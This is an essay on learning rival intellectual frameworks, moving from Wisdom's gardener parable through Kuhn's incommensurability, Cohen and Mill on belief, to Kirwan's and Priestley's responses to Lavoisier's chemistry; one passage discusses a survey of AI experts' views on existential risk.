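# Learning to think inside a rival framework: translation, bilingualism and ideological Turing tests

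## What it means to learn a rival framework, and what can follow

Learning a rival framework means studying a view one rejects until one can think in its terms, roughly as one learns a foreign language. It interests philosophers, anthropologists and psychologists because some disputes survive any amount of argument and shared evidence. The philosopher John Wisdom described one such dispute in "Gods" (1944), in a passage that Futility Closet's *The Unseen Gardener* (2011) reproduces. Two people return to their long-neglected garden and find a few of the old plants doing surprisingly well among the weeds. One concludes that a gardener has been coming. No neighbour has seen anybody, so they search the garden and study what happens to gardens that nobody tends, and each learns everything the other learns. One still believes in the gardener and the other does not. Wisdom adds that they do not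 differ about what they would find if they kept looking.

The two have the same findings but sort them differently. One sees an arrangement with "a feeling for beauty" in it, while the other presumably sees only the plants that survived. They also weigh the findings differently. The second gives the weeds a lot of weight because he thinks anyone who cared about the plants would have weeded the garden. More facts about gardens will not help. If either wants to get further, he has to find out how the garden looks to the other, and it is hard to say beforehand how that will affect his own opinion.

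### Frameworks, translation and fluency

A framework is a connected set of concepts, assumptions and standards of evidence through which a group judges claims. Outsiders tend to overlook the standards. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory of gravity because it did not explain why bodies attract each other, which followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected of any theory of mechanics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, physicists stopped regarding the question as legitimate once they had accepted the theory, until general relativity revived the question and answered it.

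The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend popularised the word "incommensurability" in 1962 for the lack of a common language that can express two theories without loss. The word comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square have no common measure because no unit, however small, goes into both a whole number of times. The diagonal is still visibly longer, and Kuhn likewise insisted that incommensurable theories can be compared. The thesis is also narrower than its reputation. Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, described it as the impossibility of defining all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other, so many terms can still carry over. "Planet" does not carry over, because in Ptolemy's astronomy the sun is a planet and the earth is not, and Copernicus reversed this. With Ptolemy's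 meanings, the Copernican sentence "Planets orbit the sun" implies that the sun orbits itself. Kuhn later traced such failures to the lexicon, his word for a community's structured stock of kind terms.

A translator already knows both languages and replaces statements in one with equivalent statements in the other. Language learning, which Kuhn also called interpretation, means coming to use the foreign concepts directly, and it is possible even where no equivalents exist. Melogno (2020) traces the distinction to Kuhn's 1983 reply to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam. They had objected that anyone who can explain an old theory in modern English has evidently translated it. Kuhn answered that the historian has learned the old language and is teaching it to the reader.

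Fluency in a framework is the ability to reason and speak within it well enough to satisfy the people who hold it. They have to be the judges, because critics will probably approve of their own summaries of their opponents' views. The ideological Turing test applies this definition by checking whether someone can state a view they reject so well that its holders take them for one of their own.

### Repeating, predicting, reasoning, believing

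People who say they "understand the other side" may mean that they can repeat its view, predict what its holders will say, or reason within that view, none of which is the same as believing it.

Repeating a rival framework's claims takes only memory. Predicting what its adherents will say or do takes more, though it need not involve understanding. A party whip can forecast a member's vote from the last fifty votes without following the member's reasons. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, G. A. Cohen (2000) imagines identical twins raised apart, one as a Presbyterian and the other as a Roman Catholic. When they meet at twenty and argue, each has heard the other's arguments before and has a reply ready, and neither changes position.

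People show that they can reason within a view by applying it to new cases, as Cohen learned to do at Oxford. When he arrived in 1961, philosophers there sorted truths into analytic ones, which are true by the meanings of their words alone ("All bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, which are true for some more substantial reason. They would ask a visitor who announced that memory falsifies experience, "Is that analytic or synthetic?", and if the visitor could only stammer, the discussion ended. Within a year Cohen enjoyed using the distinction and could apply it with some agility to whatever came up, a skill he could not have learned from a list of approved sentences.

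People can believe a framework while understanding little of it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a creed which nobody disputes shrinks in its holders' minds to "a few phrases retained by rote". He thought most Christians sincerely believed the maxims of the New Testament but followed them only as far as custom did. People can also understand a framework without believing it. Mill mentions that the Catholic Church allowed its clergy to read heretical books in order to answer them, and these clergy could presumably follow a heresy closely without believing it. Belief is therefore not the final stage of a progression that begins with repetition, and anyone who tests for understanding has to decide which of these abilities to test. Someone who has only memorised a doctrine can pass a quiz on it. Believers might fail a test of reasoning from their own creed, which is a problem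 for the definition of fluency, because that definition makes believers the judges.

### Where a fluent learner can end up

A learner who understands a rival framework converts when she adopts it as her own. Converting is easiest to justify when her old standards already favour the new view. Cohen remarks that people who believe the earth is round can reasonably call their grounds overwhelming, so someone raised among flat-earthers who learns those grounds ought to change their mind. In harder cases the learner's standards change too, and Kuhn held that no neutral procedure would then lead every competent judge to the same choice. Such a convert has reasons, but some of them will seem good only by the standards of her new framework.

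Partial movement means giving up some claims, or holding the old ones less firmly. Brian Barry, another political philosopher, recommended holding all such contested beliefs only tentatively. Martijn Boot, in an essay that shares Cohen's title, reports Barry's reasons: equally intelligent and well-informed people hold rival beliefs, and accidents play a part in who believes what. Cohen thought this advice did not go far enough, arguing that even a tentative belief is irrational if your grounds are no better than your rival's. His objection applies only to someone who concedes that the grounds are equal but still leans one way. A learner who finds the rival case better than she expected, though still somewhat weaker than her own, should move only part of the way.

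Merging two frameworks is attractive but often difficult. If two groups differ only in how much weight they give to the same considerations, a learner can settle on weights in between. If they sort the same objects into conflicting kinds, combining the frameworks produces contradictions. The sun, for example, cannot behave both as Ptolemy's planet and as Copernicus's star. Feyerabend allowed for a kind of bilingualism, in which one person uses both sets of concepts on different occasions but never in the same argument. Merging such frameworks would require new concepts that account for what each side got right, and a learner who finds them has good reason to adopt them.

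Cooperation without agreement requires much less. The two people in Wisdom's parable agree about how fast untended gardens fall into disorder, so they can weed together without settling whether the gardener exists. People can rationally act together whenever they agree on what the action will do. The cooperation fails if one of them wants to stop weeding because the gardener will do it.

Informed disagreement occurs when someone who is fluent in a view still rejects it. Kuhn's account of theory choice allows for this. On his account, scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope but weigh them differently, so they can support different theories without any of them being irrational. Barry made the same point with the example of two people who agree about a play's good and bad features but are impressed by them to different degrees.

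Cohen replied that it depends on how they explain the difference. Each can comfortably persist if he thinks his own judgement is better, but persisting looks odd if both attribute the difference to their backgrounds. His general argument was that you lack good reason to believe one view over a rival when you cannot justifiably think your grounds are better than your rival's. Many people can see that upbringing, and not better grounds, explains why they believe in one religion or politics and other people in another, so their beliefs are irrational. Cohen was not sure that the argument is sound, and it threatened his own egalitarianism. Fluency matters to the argument because someone who has learned the rival view from within can compare the grounds and may honestly be able to say that hers are better, which someone who has never examined the rival view cannot do.

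### Mill's expectation and the opposite worry

Mill expected people to benefit from comparing opposing views. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that", he wrote. He argued that in geometry all the reasons are on one side, but on any subject where opinions can differ, the truth depends on a balance between two sets of reasons. In morals, politics and religion, about three-quarters of the case for an opinion consists of answering what seems to favour a different one. He thought this true even of natural science, where someone has to show why phlogiston is the wrong explanation and oxygen the right one. He concluded that a person who does not know the opposing reasons has no ground for preferring either opinion and ought to suspend judgement.

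Mill argued that learners must hear opposing arguments in their most persuasive form, from people who believe them and defend them in earnest. Hearing them from one's own teachers, with the refutations attached, is not enough. If no such believers exist, someone has to play devil's advocate. He claimed that ninety-nine in a hundred educated men had never learned the other side this way, but gave no count to support the figure. He predicted that learners would understand the reasons for their opinion, whether they kept the old one or dropped it.

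The opposite worry is that time spent inside a view produces belief whether or not the view is true. Cohen came to suspect this of himself. He chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work because moving from Montreal to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. Harvard's leading philosopher, Willard Van Orman Quine, denied that there are any analytic truths. Cohen accepted the analytic/synthetic distinction, while philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard mostly reject it, and he could not believe that this was a coincidence. He thought the reasons offered in each place had "the added persuasiveness of personal presentation" and of personal relationships. He did part of what Mill asks by working hard at Quine's arguments in his second year, trying not to let his wishes decide. He judged the arguments bad, but he studied them at Oxford, with the help of several articles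 against Quine, and never sat in Quine's seminar.

Mill wants learners to meet a view at its most persuasive, among people who believe it, but Cohen suspects that such company produced his own belief. The Catholic Church's rule on heretical books limited this kind of exposure. Trusted clergy could read them, but lay people needed special permission, which was hard to get. Mill granted that the rule gave the Church well-prepared defenders. He objected that education without freedom can produce a clever courtroom advocate but never a broad mind.

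*"Gods" Revisited*, a reply to Wisdom, tells a story that shows how hard the question is to settle from either side. On a remote island, nobody can see anything in a picture except patches of paint. A visiting eye doctor offers an operation, and some islanders who accept it later report seeing faces in ponds and scenes in paintings. The others conclude that the operation causes hallucinations, and they demand proof that does not rely on anyone who has had it. The paper uses the story to defend religious believers, who may have evidence that unbelievers cannot get. Readers can see pictures themselves, so they know the patients are right. The islanders who refused cannot, and to them a doctor who damaged people's eyes would look much the same.

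### What evidence could decide, and the trouble with volunteers

Researchers can do somewhat better than the islanders because they can compare groups of learners. They would need to measure beliefs before and after the learning, to tell converts from people who already leaned that way. They should assign learners to views at random. They should also test fluency, because a person whose opinion has not changed may simply not have learned anything. A follow-up some months later should then separate a change of mind from a mood or politeness towards the teacher.

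Even if people who study a view do move towards it, the reason for the shift may remain unclear. Mill's admirers will say that the learners have met good reasons, and the worriers will say that they have spent too long in one kind of company. The obvious test is to have half of the learners study the view and the other half its opposite, and then to have them swap. If people end up convinced of whatever they studied last, their learning does not track the truth. If most of them settle on the same side regardless of the order, Mill's expectation looks much better, though a shared bias could also produce that result.

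Outside experiments, people choose which views to study, which creates a selection problem. Philosophers who specialise in religion are far more likely than other philosophers to believe in God. This may be because the arguments persuade those who study them, or because believers are more likely to take up the subject. People also choose when to stop studying a view. If those who dislike it give up early, those who remain will look like converts even if nobody has changed their mind. Cohen, however, chose Oxford for a reason unrelated to the doctrine he picked up there, whereas some of the Harvard students may have gone there because they already admired Quine.

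A survey on AI risk can be read in more than one way because of the selection problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, questioned 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who knew the vocabulary of AI safety research were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about the risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

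That would be Mill's diagnosis, and it may be right. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Field also found that the more worried respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to blame the worry on ignorance. The correlations are modest. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will share sub-goals such as self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with the opinion that people overstate catastrophic risks, or about 5% of the variance. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and Field concedes that those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

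The survey also contained a small experiment, which avoids part of the problem. Respondents rated nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth, as a control, was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinion shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. Field takes this as a sign that worldviews are robust and resist new material, but the experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. Respondents rated their own familiarity with the concepts, but the survey did not test it or follow up later. The reading took under five minutes, which is far too short to teach anyone a framework. Because 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, only a large shift would have been detectable.

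## Thomas Kuhn and the phlogiston chemists: a theory learned as a second language

Kuhn came to think of old theories as foreign languages after struggling with Aristotle's *Physics*, which seemed to make no sense. In the summer of 1947 he was preparing lectures on the origins of seventeenth-century mechanics for a Harvard science course he was working on with James Conant, the university's president. He thought he first had to find out what Galileo's and Newton's predecessors had known, and according to *What Did Aristotle Teach Kuhn*, this soon led him to the discussion of motion in the *Physics*. Much of it looked like very bad mechanics, and he could not believe that someone as extraordinary as Aristotle had written it.

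In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Kuhn began to see patterns in the passages of Aristotle that had baffled him, and then the whole text made sense at once, because he had reinterpreted a few central words. The most important was "motion", the usual translation of the Greek *kinesis*. Kuhn had been reading it as change of place. Aristotle used it for any change from one end point to another, so growing taller and falling to the ground are both motions. A reader with Newton in mind keeps looking for speeds and forces in passages about where a change starts and finishes.

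It is doubtful that Kuhn's insight came suddenly. Jarnicki and Greif (2022), in *The 'Aristotle Experience' Revisited*, compare his accounts of the episode and find that they changed. At first he described a mismatch between the textbook image of science and what he found in historical sources. He began to call the experience a revelation only after he learned of the English translation of a 1935 book by Ludwik Fleck, a bacteriologist who had already called different styles of scientific thinking incommensurable. The episode is therefore poor evidence that people learn a framework suddenly. What Kuhn says about the word "motion" is more reliable, since anyone can check it against Aristotle's text.

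Kuhn had no Aristotelians to correct him, so he took the disappearance of the absurdities as evidence that he had understood. His method was to assume that when an intelligent author seems to write nonsense, the reader has probably misunderstood a word, and can use the apparent nonsense to work out which one. Applying this to Max Planck's early papers on radiation, he concluded that before 1907 Planck's "energy element" was only a mental division of a continuous range of energies, not yet an indivisible quantum. Other historians of physics have disputed that reading. A reader who looks for coherence can usually find some, but it may not be what the author meant.

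### From translating to learning

Kuhn's first account of how scientists cross such gaps relied on translation. Critics of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) had complained that people without a common language cannot reason with each other, so on his view a change of theory would be a leap in the dark. Kindi's *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation* (2017) follows his answers over three decades. In the Postscript he added to *Structure* in 1969, Kuhn wrote that scientists whose communication has broken down can recognise each other as members of different language communities and become translators. Each side can then see, at least in part, what the other's theory achieves, which helps persuasion. *Kuhn on Translation* (2024) presents this as a difficult task, because the translator has to create meaning and cannot simply transfer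 it, though readers of *Structure* tended to find the remark reassuring.

Kuhn thought a scientist could be persuaded by the arguments for a new theory, and even work with it, while remaining a foreigner in a foreign environment. To make the theory his own, the scientist had to "go native", which meant thinking in the new language rather than translating out of it. Kuhn did not believe that people could decide to do this, however good their reasons. At some point they notice that it has happened. In 1969 he described learning a theory thoroughly and coming to hold it as more or less one process.

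By his 1982 conference paper *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn had distinguished learning a language from translating it. He considered Quine's imaginary linguist, who has to work out what people mean when no outsider knows their language. Kuhn now argued that she was learning the language, and that if she succeeded she would be bilingual but might still be unable to translate. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre has a similar idea of acquiring "a second first language". In *Dubbing and Redubbing* (1990), Kuhn wrote that a speaker of one language can, with enough imagination and effort, understand anything that people say in another.

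Once Kuhn separated the two, he no longer had any reason to expect a fluent learner to convert. Kuhn himself had learned Aristotle's physics well enough to explain it and still believed modern physics, as historians of science normally do. But if chemists can know both systems perfectly well, "going native" no longer explains why most of them gave up the old one, and the explanation has to be something other than knowing the systems.

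Kuhn made another large concession in the book he left unfinished when he died in 1996, published with other late texts in *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn* (2022). In 1962 he had written that the two sides of a scientific dispute are always slightly at cross-purposes. Bojana Mladenović reports in her *Editor's Introduction* that he later thought they could always understand each other, because they have had the same training and recognise the same difficulties. He also thought that the gaps between rival ways of doing science grow over time, and that a revolution looks sudden and complete only from a great distance. On this later view, the trouble he had understanding Aristotle is mostly a problem for historians looking back over a long period.

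### The lexicon and the no-overlap principle

The words in a lexicon depend on each other. Students learn "force" from cases, such as a stretched spring or a push, together with sentences like Newton's laws, rather than from a definition. They also have to unlearn the belief, which children share with Aristotelians, that a thrown ball needs a force to keep it going and a spinning top does not. Kuhn remembered a contrived lecture demonstration, in which a block of ice slid along a sheet of glass, that helped him undo this intuition. Because students learn the laws together with the words, they pick up beliefs about the world along with the vocabulary.

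Students need not learn these terms in the same way. One might learn "mass" through the second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and then learn the law of gravity as a discovery. Another might learn "mass" through the law of gravity and then learn the second law as a discovery. They will agree about every object and measurement, and neither will notice a difference. But if the moon's orbit stops fitting the theory, the first student will be willing to change the law of gravity and very reluctant to change the second law, while the other will be the reverse. Two people can therefore be equally fluent in a theory and still give up different parts of it when it fails to fit the evidence.

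Some words in a lexicon name kinds, and for these Kuhn had a rule. In *The Road Since Structure* (1991) he said that no two kind terms may overlap in what they refer to unless one is a subdivision of the other. No dog is also a cat, and no gold ring is also a silver ring. Put formally, for any two kinds A and B in the same lexicon, one of these must hold:

A ⊆ B, or B ⊆ A, or A ∩ B = ∅.

In Kuhn's account, two kinds in a classification cannot partly overlap. Either one contains the other or they have no members in common. The duck-billed platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young, broke this rule for eighteenth-century naturalists. Kuhn thought that adding a category for it was not enough, and that they had to redesign part of the classification, which slightly changed the meaning of "mammal".

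"Planet" shows how the rule can separate two whole theories. Ptolemy's planets were the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus's were Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The two classes share five members, but neither contains the other, because Ptolemy's also includes the Sun and the Moon and Copernicus's also includes the Earth. By the rule, they therefore cannot both be kinds in one lexicon.

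A modern astronomer can define "Ptolemaic planet" by listing the seven bodies, but a list doesn't carry the expectations that people form when they learn that something belongs to a kind. Ptolemy's astronomers expected a planet to go round the Earth. Anyone who used both "planet" and "Ptolemaic planet" as names of real kinds would have to expect Mars to circle both the Sun and the Earth. To avoid the contradiction, she has to drop the expectations from one of the words, which turns it into a label for a list, and then she can no longer say what Ptolemy was saying.

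The rule has exceptions that Kuhn never fully sorted out. Some poisons are minerals and some come from plants, so "poison" and "mineral" overlap without confusing anyone. Kuhn could explain such cases by distinguishing natural kinds, which people sort by likeness, from kinds that people sort by function. It is less clear what he would have done with "mass" and "force". He called such terms singletons because they have no contrasting partners, as "dog" has "cat", and Mladenović found passages in his notes where he seems to doubt that the rule applies to all of them. That is a serious gap, because he also thought singletons were the main places where the old and new theories of mature physics fail to match. The rule should work best for classifications of substances, which made up most of eighteenth-century chemistry.

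### Why "dephlogisticated air" will not fit into modern chemistry

According to the phlogiston theory, which the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl popularized early in the eighteenth century, things burn because they contain phlogiston, which they give off as they burn. A candle in a closed jar goes out because the air in the jar can absorb only so much phlogiston. When a metal turns to powder on heating, it has lost its phlogiston, and the powder that remains is its calx. Heating the calx with charcoal, which is full of phlogiston, restores the metal. The theory also explained why metals are much more alike than their ores are, since all metals contain phlogiston.

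In 1774 Joseph Priestley, an English minister and chemist, heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned very vigorously. He reasoned that this air absorbed phlogiston so readily because it contained hardly any, and he called it dephlogisticated air. Antoine Lavoisier in Paris came to describe the same gas as oxygen, a substance that combines with things when they burn. The calx weighs more than the mercury it formed from because it contains oxygen.

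The two systems take the same materials apart differently:

| Material | Phlogiston chemists | Lavoisier |
|---|---|---|
| A metal | Calx joined with phlogiston | An element |
| The calx of a metal | What is left when phlogiston goes | Metal joined with oxygen |
| Sulphur | Vitriolic acid joined with phlogiston | An element |
| Water | An element | Hydrogen joined with oxygen |
| The gas from red calx of mercury | Air with its phlogiston removed | Oxygen |

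Much as with "planet", the two sides' classes of simple bodies overlap, but neither contains the other. Both sides counted quicklime as simple. Stahl's followers also counted the calxes as simple and the metals as compounds, while Lavoisier did the opposite.

Suppose a modern chemist tries to add "dephlogisticated air" to her vocabulary. If she treats it as an old name for oxygen, she will usually identify the right gas. But a phlogiston chemist would say that dephlogisticated air feeds a flame because it has room for phlogiston, and if she puts "oxygen" into that sentence she gets a falsehood that mixes two theories. If she instead keeps the original sense, air from which someone has removed the phlogiston, the term applies to nothing, because no air ever contained phlogiston, and she can't use it to refer to the gas in Priestley's jar. She also has to learn the term together with others,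 since explaining it requires "phlogiston", and explaining "phlogiston" requires "principle", the old word for an ingredient that gives bodies a characteristic property. Kindi reports Kuhn's view that "principle" has since lost all chemical significance and that "element" has taken on extra functions.

Kuhn thought historians had to learn the whole set of old terms and use it, both for themselves and for their readers. But he insisted that they keep it apart from their own vocabulary, and that everyone in a conversation know at all times which set the speakers are using. For a modern chemist, the sentence "Ice is water" is true, because ice, water and steam are all H₂O. For chemists in 1750 it was false, because they still distinguished substances mainly by roughly the differences between solids, liquids and gases, and being liquid was essential to water. A historian who switches between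 the two senses in the middle of a paragraph will make the old chemists look stupid. Mladenović describes the same burden on bilingual people, who can more easily see that nature does not force any one set of categories on us, but must always be aware of which community they are talking to.

### Can there be an untranslatable theory at all?

Davidson complained that Kuhn had described the untranslatable in plain English. He also argued, in the best-known line of his attack, that different points of view make sense only given "a common co-ordinate system on which to plot them" (quoted in Lazurca, 2019, *Translating the Incommensurable*). If there is a common system, the views are less different than Kuhn claimed.

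The argument behind the line has two parts, and the first concerns complete failure of translation. Someone who claims that a group has a wholly different conceptual scheme is claiming that they have a language, that much of what they say in it is true, and that none of it can be translated into ours. Davidson thought we could understand what it would be for their sentences to be true only through sentences of our own. If we could translate nothing they said, we would have no reason to think their noises were a language.

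The second part of Davidson's argument, about partial failures of translation, is the one that threatens Kuhn. To work out what strangers mean, we need some idea of what they believe, and vice versa. Davidson's solution, which he called charity, was to assume that they are mostly right by our standards and use that assumption to fix the meanings of their words. When a remark still sounds odd, we can read it as a strange belief in familiar words or as an ordinary belief in words with a strange meaning, and Davidson held that no evidence could ever force the choice. If so, nobody can establish that Priestley had different concepts rather than false beliefs about mercury.

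In 1978 the philosopher Philip Kitcher examined the phlogiston case. He asked what a chemist was referring to each time the chemist used an old term, rather than looking for one modern equivalent. A speaker can attach a word to something by describing it or by pointing at a sample. When Priestley introduced "dephlogisticated air" as air with the phlogiston removed, he was referring to nothing, because phlogiston does not exist. But when he breathed some and reported that his chest felt light and easy afterwards, he was referring to oxygen. "Phlogiston" itself may sometimes refer to hydrogen, and the statement that one thing is richer in phlogiston than another may be a statement about which has the greater affinity for oxygen. By this method, much of what the phlogiston chemists said was true, and modern chemists can identify which parts.

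In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn replied that Kitcher had described interpretation and called it translation. He agreed that historians can and must use modern terms to work out what the old ones referred to. But if a translator then writes "oxygen" in one line, "hydrogen" in another and nothing in a third, the reader will see a string of unrelated assertions, some true and some silly, and will not know why a sensible person put them together. Priestley thought that burning, breathing and the making of metals were all movements of one substance. That idea was the theory's main attraction, and the translation loses it.

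I think Kitcher and Kuhn are each right about a different task. Kitcher's method is the one to use for finding out whether Priestley's experiments support a modern claim, and a reader who had only Kuhn's would be stuck. But Kitcher's patchwork is nearly useless for finding out why Priestley expected what he did. Kuhn's reply also relies on a very strict idea of translation. *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes it as an almost mechanical activity, governed by a manual that states which string of words may replace which without changing truth to falsehood. Human translators do not work like that. Kindi argues that a person fluent in both languages can treat each difficult word as a problem and find a good solution to it, with no general rule and no guarantee. So a bilingual person could translate much of what Kuhn calls untranslatable, even though a manual could not.

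### Comparing without translating

Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, defends the distinction Kuhn needs between translating a language and understanding it. Translation is a relation between two languages and depends on whether one can express what is said in the other, while understanding is a relation between a person and a language. Small children learn their mother tongue without translating it from anything, and a true bilingual does not understand one language by way of the other. It is therefore coherent to say that someone understands a theory that cannot be translated into their own terms.

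He also has an answer to the demand for a common system of co-ordinates. Both sides share a natural language, and a theory's special vocabulary is only a small part of it. Priestley and Lavoisier could both say in ordinary words that a candle burned brightly in the gas, or how much a calx weighed. People can also use the shared language to discuss the special vocabularies, as when someone explains in English what a phlogiston chemist would have meant by "principle". Finally, two statements can conflict even if their terms differ in meaning, provided that the terms refer to the same things. If one chemist says that the gas in a jar is a simple body and another says that it contains phlogiston, they are making conflicting claims about the same gas.

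Sankey admits that some theoretical terms may have no equivalent even in the shared language, in which case a person can learn them only in the context of the theory, as Kuhn said. Because many good scientific theories have turned out false, Sankey advises against the charitable assumption that a scientist's theories are mostly true. He proposes the weaker assumption that the scientist's beliefs are rational, given the evidence and ideas of the time. We can start learning from that assumption without having to match the scientist's sentences with our own.

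This answers Davidson's first argument, which applies only to complete failure of translation, something Kuhn did not claim after the early years. It only weakens the second. When Priestley said that mercury was a compound and Lavoisier said that it was an element, they seem to have meant much the same by "compound", something chemists could in theory take apart, and to have disagreed about mercury. So the overlapping classes of simple bodies look less like Kuhn's planets than they did at first, and more like an ordinary dispute about the facts. "Principle" is a better case for Kuhn, because we have no word for an ingredient that carries a property with it. But Lavoisier also used the word in this sense. He named oxygen as the maker of acids and called it the acidifying principle, so on this point he and Priestley were closer to each other than either is to a modern chemist.

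Only a modest thesis survives. A few clusters of terms from a past science resist exact translation. A modern reader has to learn the terms in each cluster together and keep them separate from her own, or she will misread the texts. I would not conclude much more than that. Rival scientists can still compare their theories, as the chemists of the 1780s did in great detail.

### Richard Kirwan changes his mind

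Richard Kirwan, an Irish chemist working in London, published *An Essay on Phlogiston, and the Constitution of Acids* in 1787. It was the most careful defence of the phlogiston theory, and the Paris chemists took it seriously enough to publish it themselves. Marie-Anne Lavoisier translated it into French, and the 1788 edition printed the whole text with rebuttals by her husband Antoine, Guyton de Morveau, Laplace, Monge, Berthollet and Fourcroy. Kirwan's second English edition, in 1789, included their notes in English and his replies, so readers could follow the dispute point by point.

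Kirwan's theory was clever, and it shows how much of the new chemistry a phlogiston chemist could absorb. He identified phlogiston with inflammable air, the light gas that the French had just renamed hydrogen. This made phlogiston a substance that anyone could collect and weigh. The great embarrassment of the old theory was that metals gain weight when they turn to calx, though they are supposed to be losing something. Kirwan accepted the gain and accounted for it like this. Let a metal be an earth E joined with phlogiston P. When the metal is heated in air, its phlogiston combines with dephlogisticated air D to form fixed air, the gas we call carbon dioxide, and the fixed air stays in the calx:

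metal = E + P

calx = E + (P + D)

The difference between the two is the gain in weight, which is D, the dephlogisticated air that the metal has absorbed. Lavoisier's calx is metal plus oxygen, so he attributes the same gain in weight to the same gas. Kirwan could even explain why red calx of mercury turns back into metal without any charcoal to supply phlogiston, a fact that had been a strong argument for the French. On his account, the phlogiston was already in the fixed air. Heat breaks the fixed air up, the phlogiston returns to the metal and the dephlogisticated air escapes.

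Chemists could not decide between these accounts by weighing. But only Kirwan's required inflammable air and dephlogisticated air to combine into fixed air. Burning pure inflammable air in dephlogisticated air produces water. Inflammable gas from plant or animal matter does give fixed air when it burns, but that gas contains carbon, so a chemist had to be sure that his sample was pure. Early in 1791 Kirwan wrote to Berthollet that he was laying down his arms and abandoning phlogiston because, he said, he knew of no reliable experiment in which pure inflammable air had produced fixed air. Without one, he could not maintain that metals contained phlogiston.

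Kirwan did what Mill recommends by answering the other side's own advocates in print, and then he changed his mind. Both sides could state the deciding question in shared words, about gases that both could collect. He could see the force of the objection without first going native. He knew which claim his theory rested on and gave the theory up when he could no longer support that claim, so his letter does not read like a leap in the dark.

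The French chemists were just as bilingual. Lavoisier had learned his chemistry from phlogiston chemists. Guyton had defended phlogiston for years and converted around the time that Kirwan's essay appeared. Fourcroy had set out the two theories side by side for his students before he committed himself to the new one. Kirwan's critics could therefore attack his theory on its own terms, and did, while he replied with the same analyses of gases that they used. None of these men took a formal test of fluency, but each side had living opponents who could object if their theory was misrepresented, a check Kuhn lacked when he interpreted Aristotle.

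Chemists who knew both systems mostly moved from phlogiston to Lavoisier's, which is some evidence for Mill's expectation. It would be better evidence if they had moved independently. Berthollet converted in 1785, and the others followed over the next few years, in a small community whose members wrote to each other constantly. The French group also set the vocabulary. In 1787 four of its members published a new system of chemical names in which a calx became an oxide, so a student who learned the name also learned Lavoisier's analysis of the substance. Within a few years it was hard to find the best new chemistry written in any other terms. The new names illustrate Kuhn's point about lexicons, and they probably did more to recruit young chemists than to persuade Kirwan, who was in his fifties and already had a position to defend.

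### Joseph Priestley does not

Priestley had nearly gone the same way. In 1783 he admitted that he had found Lavoisier's case against phlogiston plausible and had been much inclined to adopt it, but his own experiments led him to keep the phlogiston theory. He heated a calx of lead in inflammable air, watched the gas disappear and got lead, as if the calx had taken in the phlogiston it lacked. Lavoisier's followers said that the inflammable air had joined with the oxygen in the calx to make water.

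Priestley rejected the French theory even though he had learned its language. In 1796 he published *Considerations on the Doctrine of Phlogiston*, addressed to the surviving French chemists who had answered Kirwan. He remarked that almost everyone now used the new names, so chemists were "under the necessity of learning the new language" whether they accepted the system or not. He knew it well enough to argue against the theory on its own terms. On the French account, inflammable air comes from the breaking up of water. Priestley took charcoal and finery cinder, the scale that forms on hot iron, dried both as thoroughly as he could, and heated them together. They gave off a great deal of inflammable air, and he asked where the water could have come from.

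This was a good objection, and for several years nobody had a satisfactory answer. Then, around 1801, William Cruickshank, a chemist at Woolwich, showed that Priestley's gas was carbon monoxide, a flammable compound of carbon and oxygen, and not hydrogen. The oxygen came from the cinder and the carbon from the charcoal, so no water was needed. Priestley disputed this as well, and he was still defending phlogiston when he died in 1804.

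Kuhn used Priestley as his example of a scientist who would not change his mind. Patton's *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again* notes that Kuhn openly accepted that some sceptics may never be persuaded. Kuhn thought a historian could call Priestley unreasonable for resisting as long as he did, but could not find a point at which his resistance became illogical. That seems fair for 1796, when Priestley's objection about finery cinder was still open. I would be less generous after Cruickshank answered the objection, though even then Priestley was disputing experiments and not just being stubborn.

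Since Priestley and Kirwan both knew the two systems, fluency cannot explain why Kirwan gave up phlogiston and Priestley did not. One explanation is that Kirwan had tied his version of phlogiston to the production of fixed air, and when that failed he had nothing left to revise. Priestley relied on a range of separate experiments, and no single result could refute them all. They resemble Kuhn's two physics students, who learned the same words by different routes and would give up different laws.

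Historians have offered other explanations, based more on what each side valued. In *Science as Public Culture* (1992), Jan Golinski connects Priestley's chemistry with his belief that experiments should be cheap and simple enough for many people to repeat. Lavoisier's proof that water is a compound relied on costly apparatus and very exact weighing, and Priestley distrusted results that so few people could check. When he burned hydrogen and oxygen together himself, he often got some acid with the water, which he took as a sign that the French had tidied up their results. We now know that the acid came from traces of nitrogen in the gases. Hasok Chang argues in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) that the phlogiston chemists cared more about explaining everything in their field, and Lavoisier's party more about simplicity. He thinks that chemists dropped phlogiston too early, because they lost its explanation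 of why metals are alike and had no replacement for about a century.

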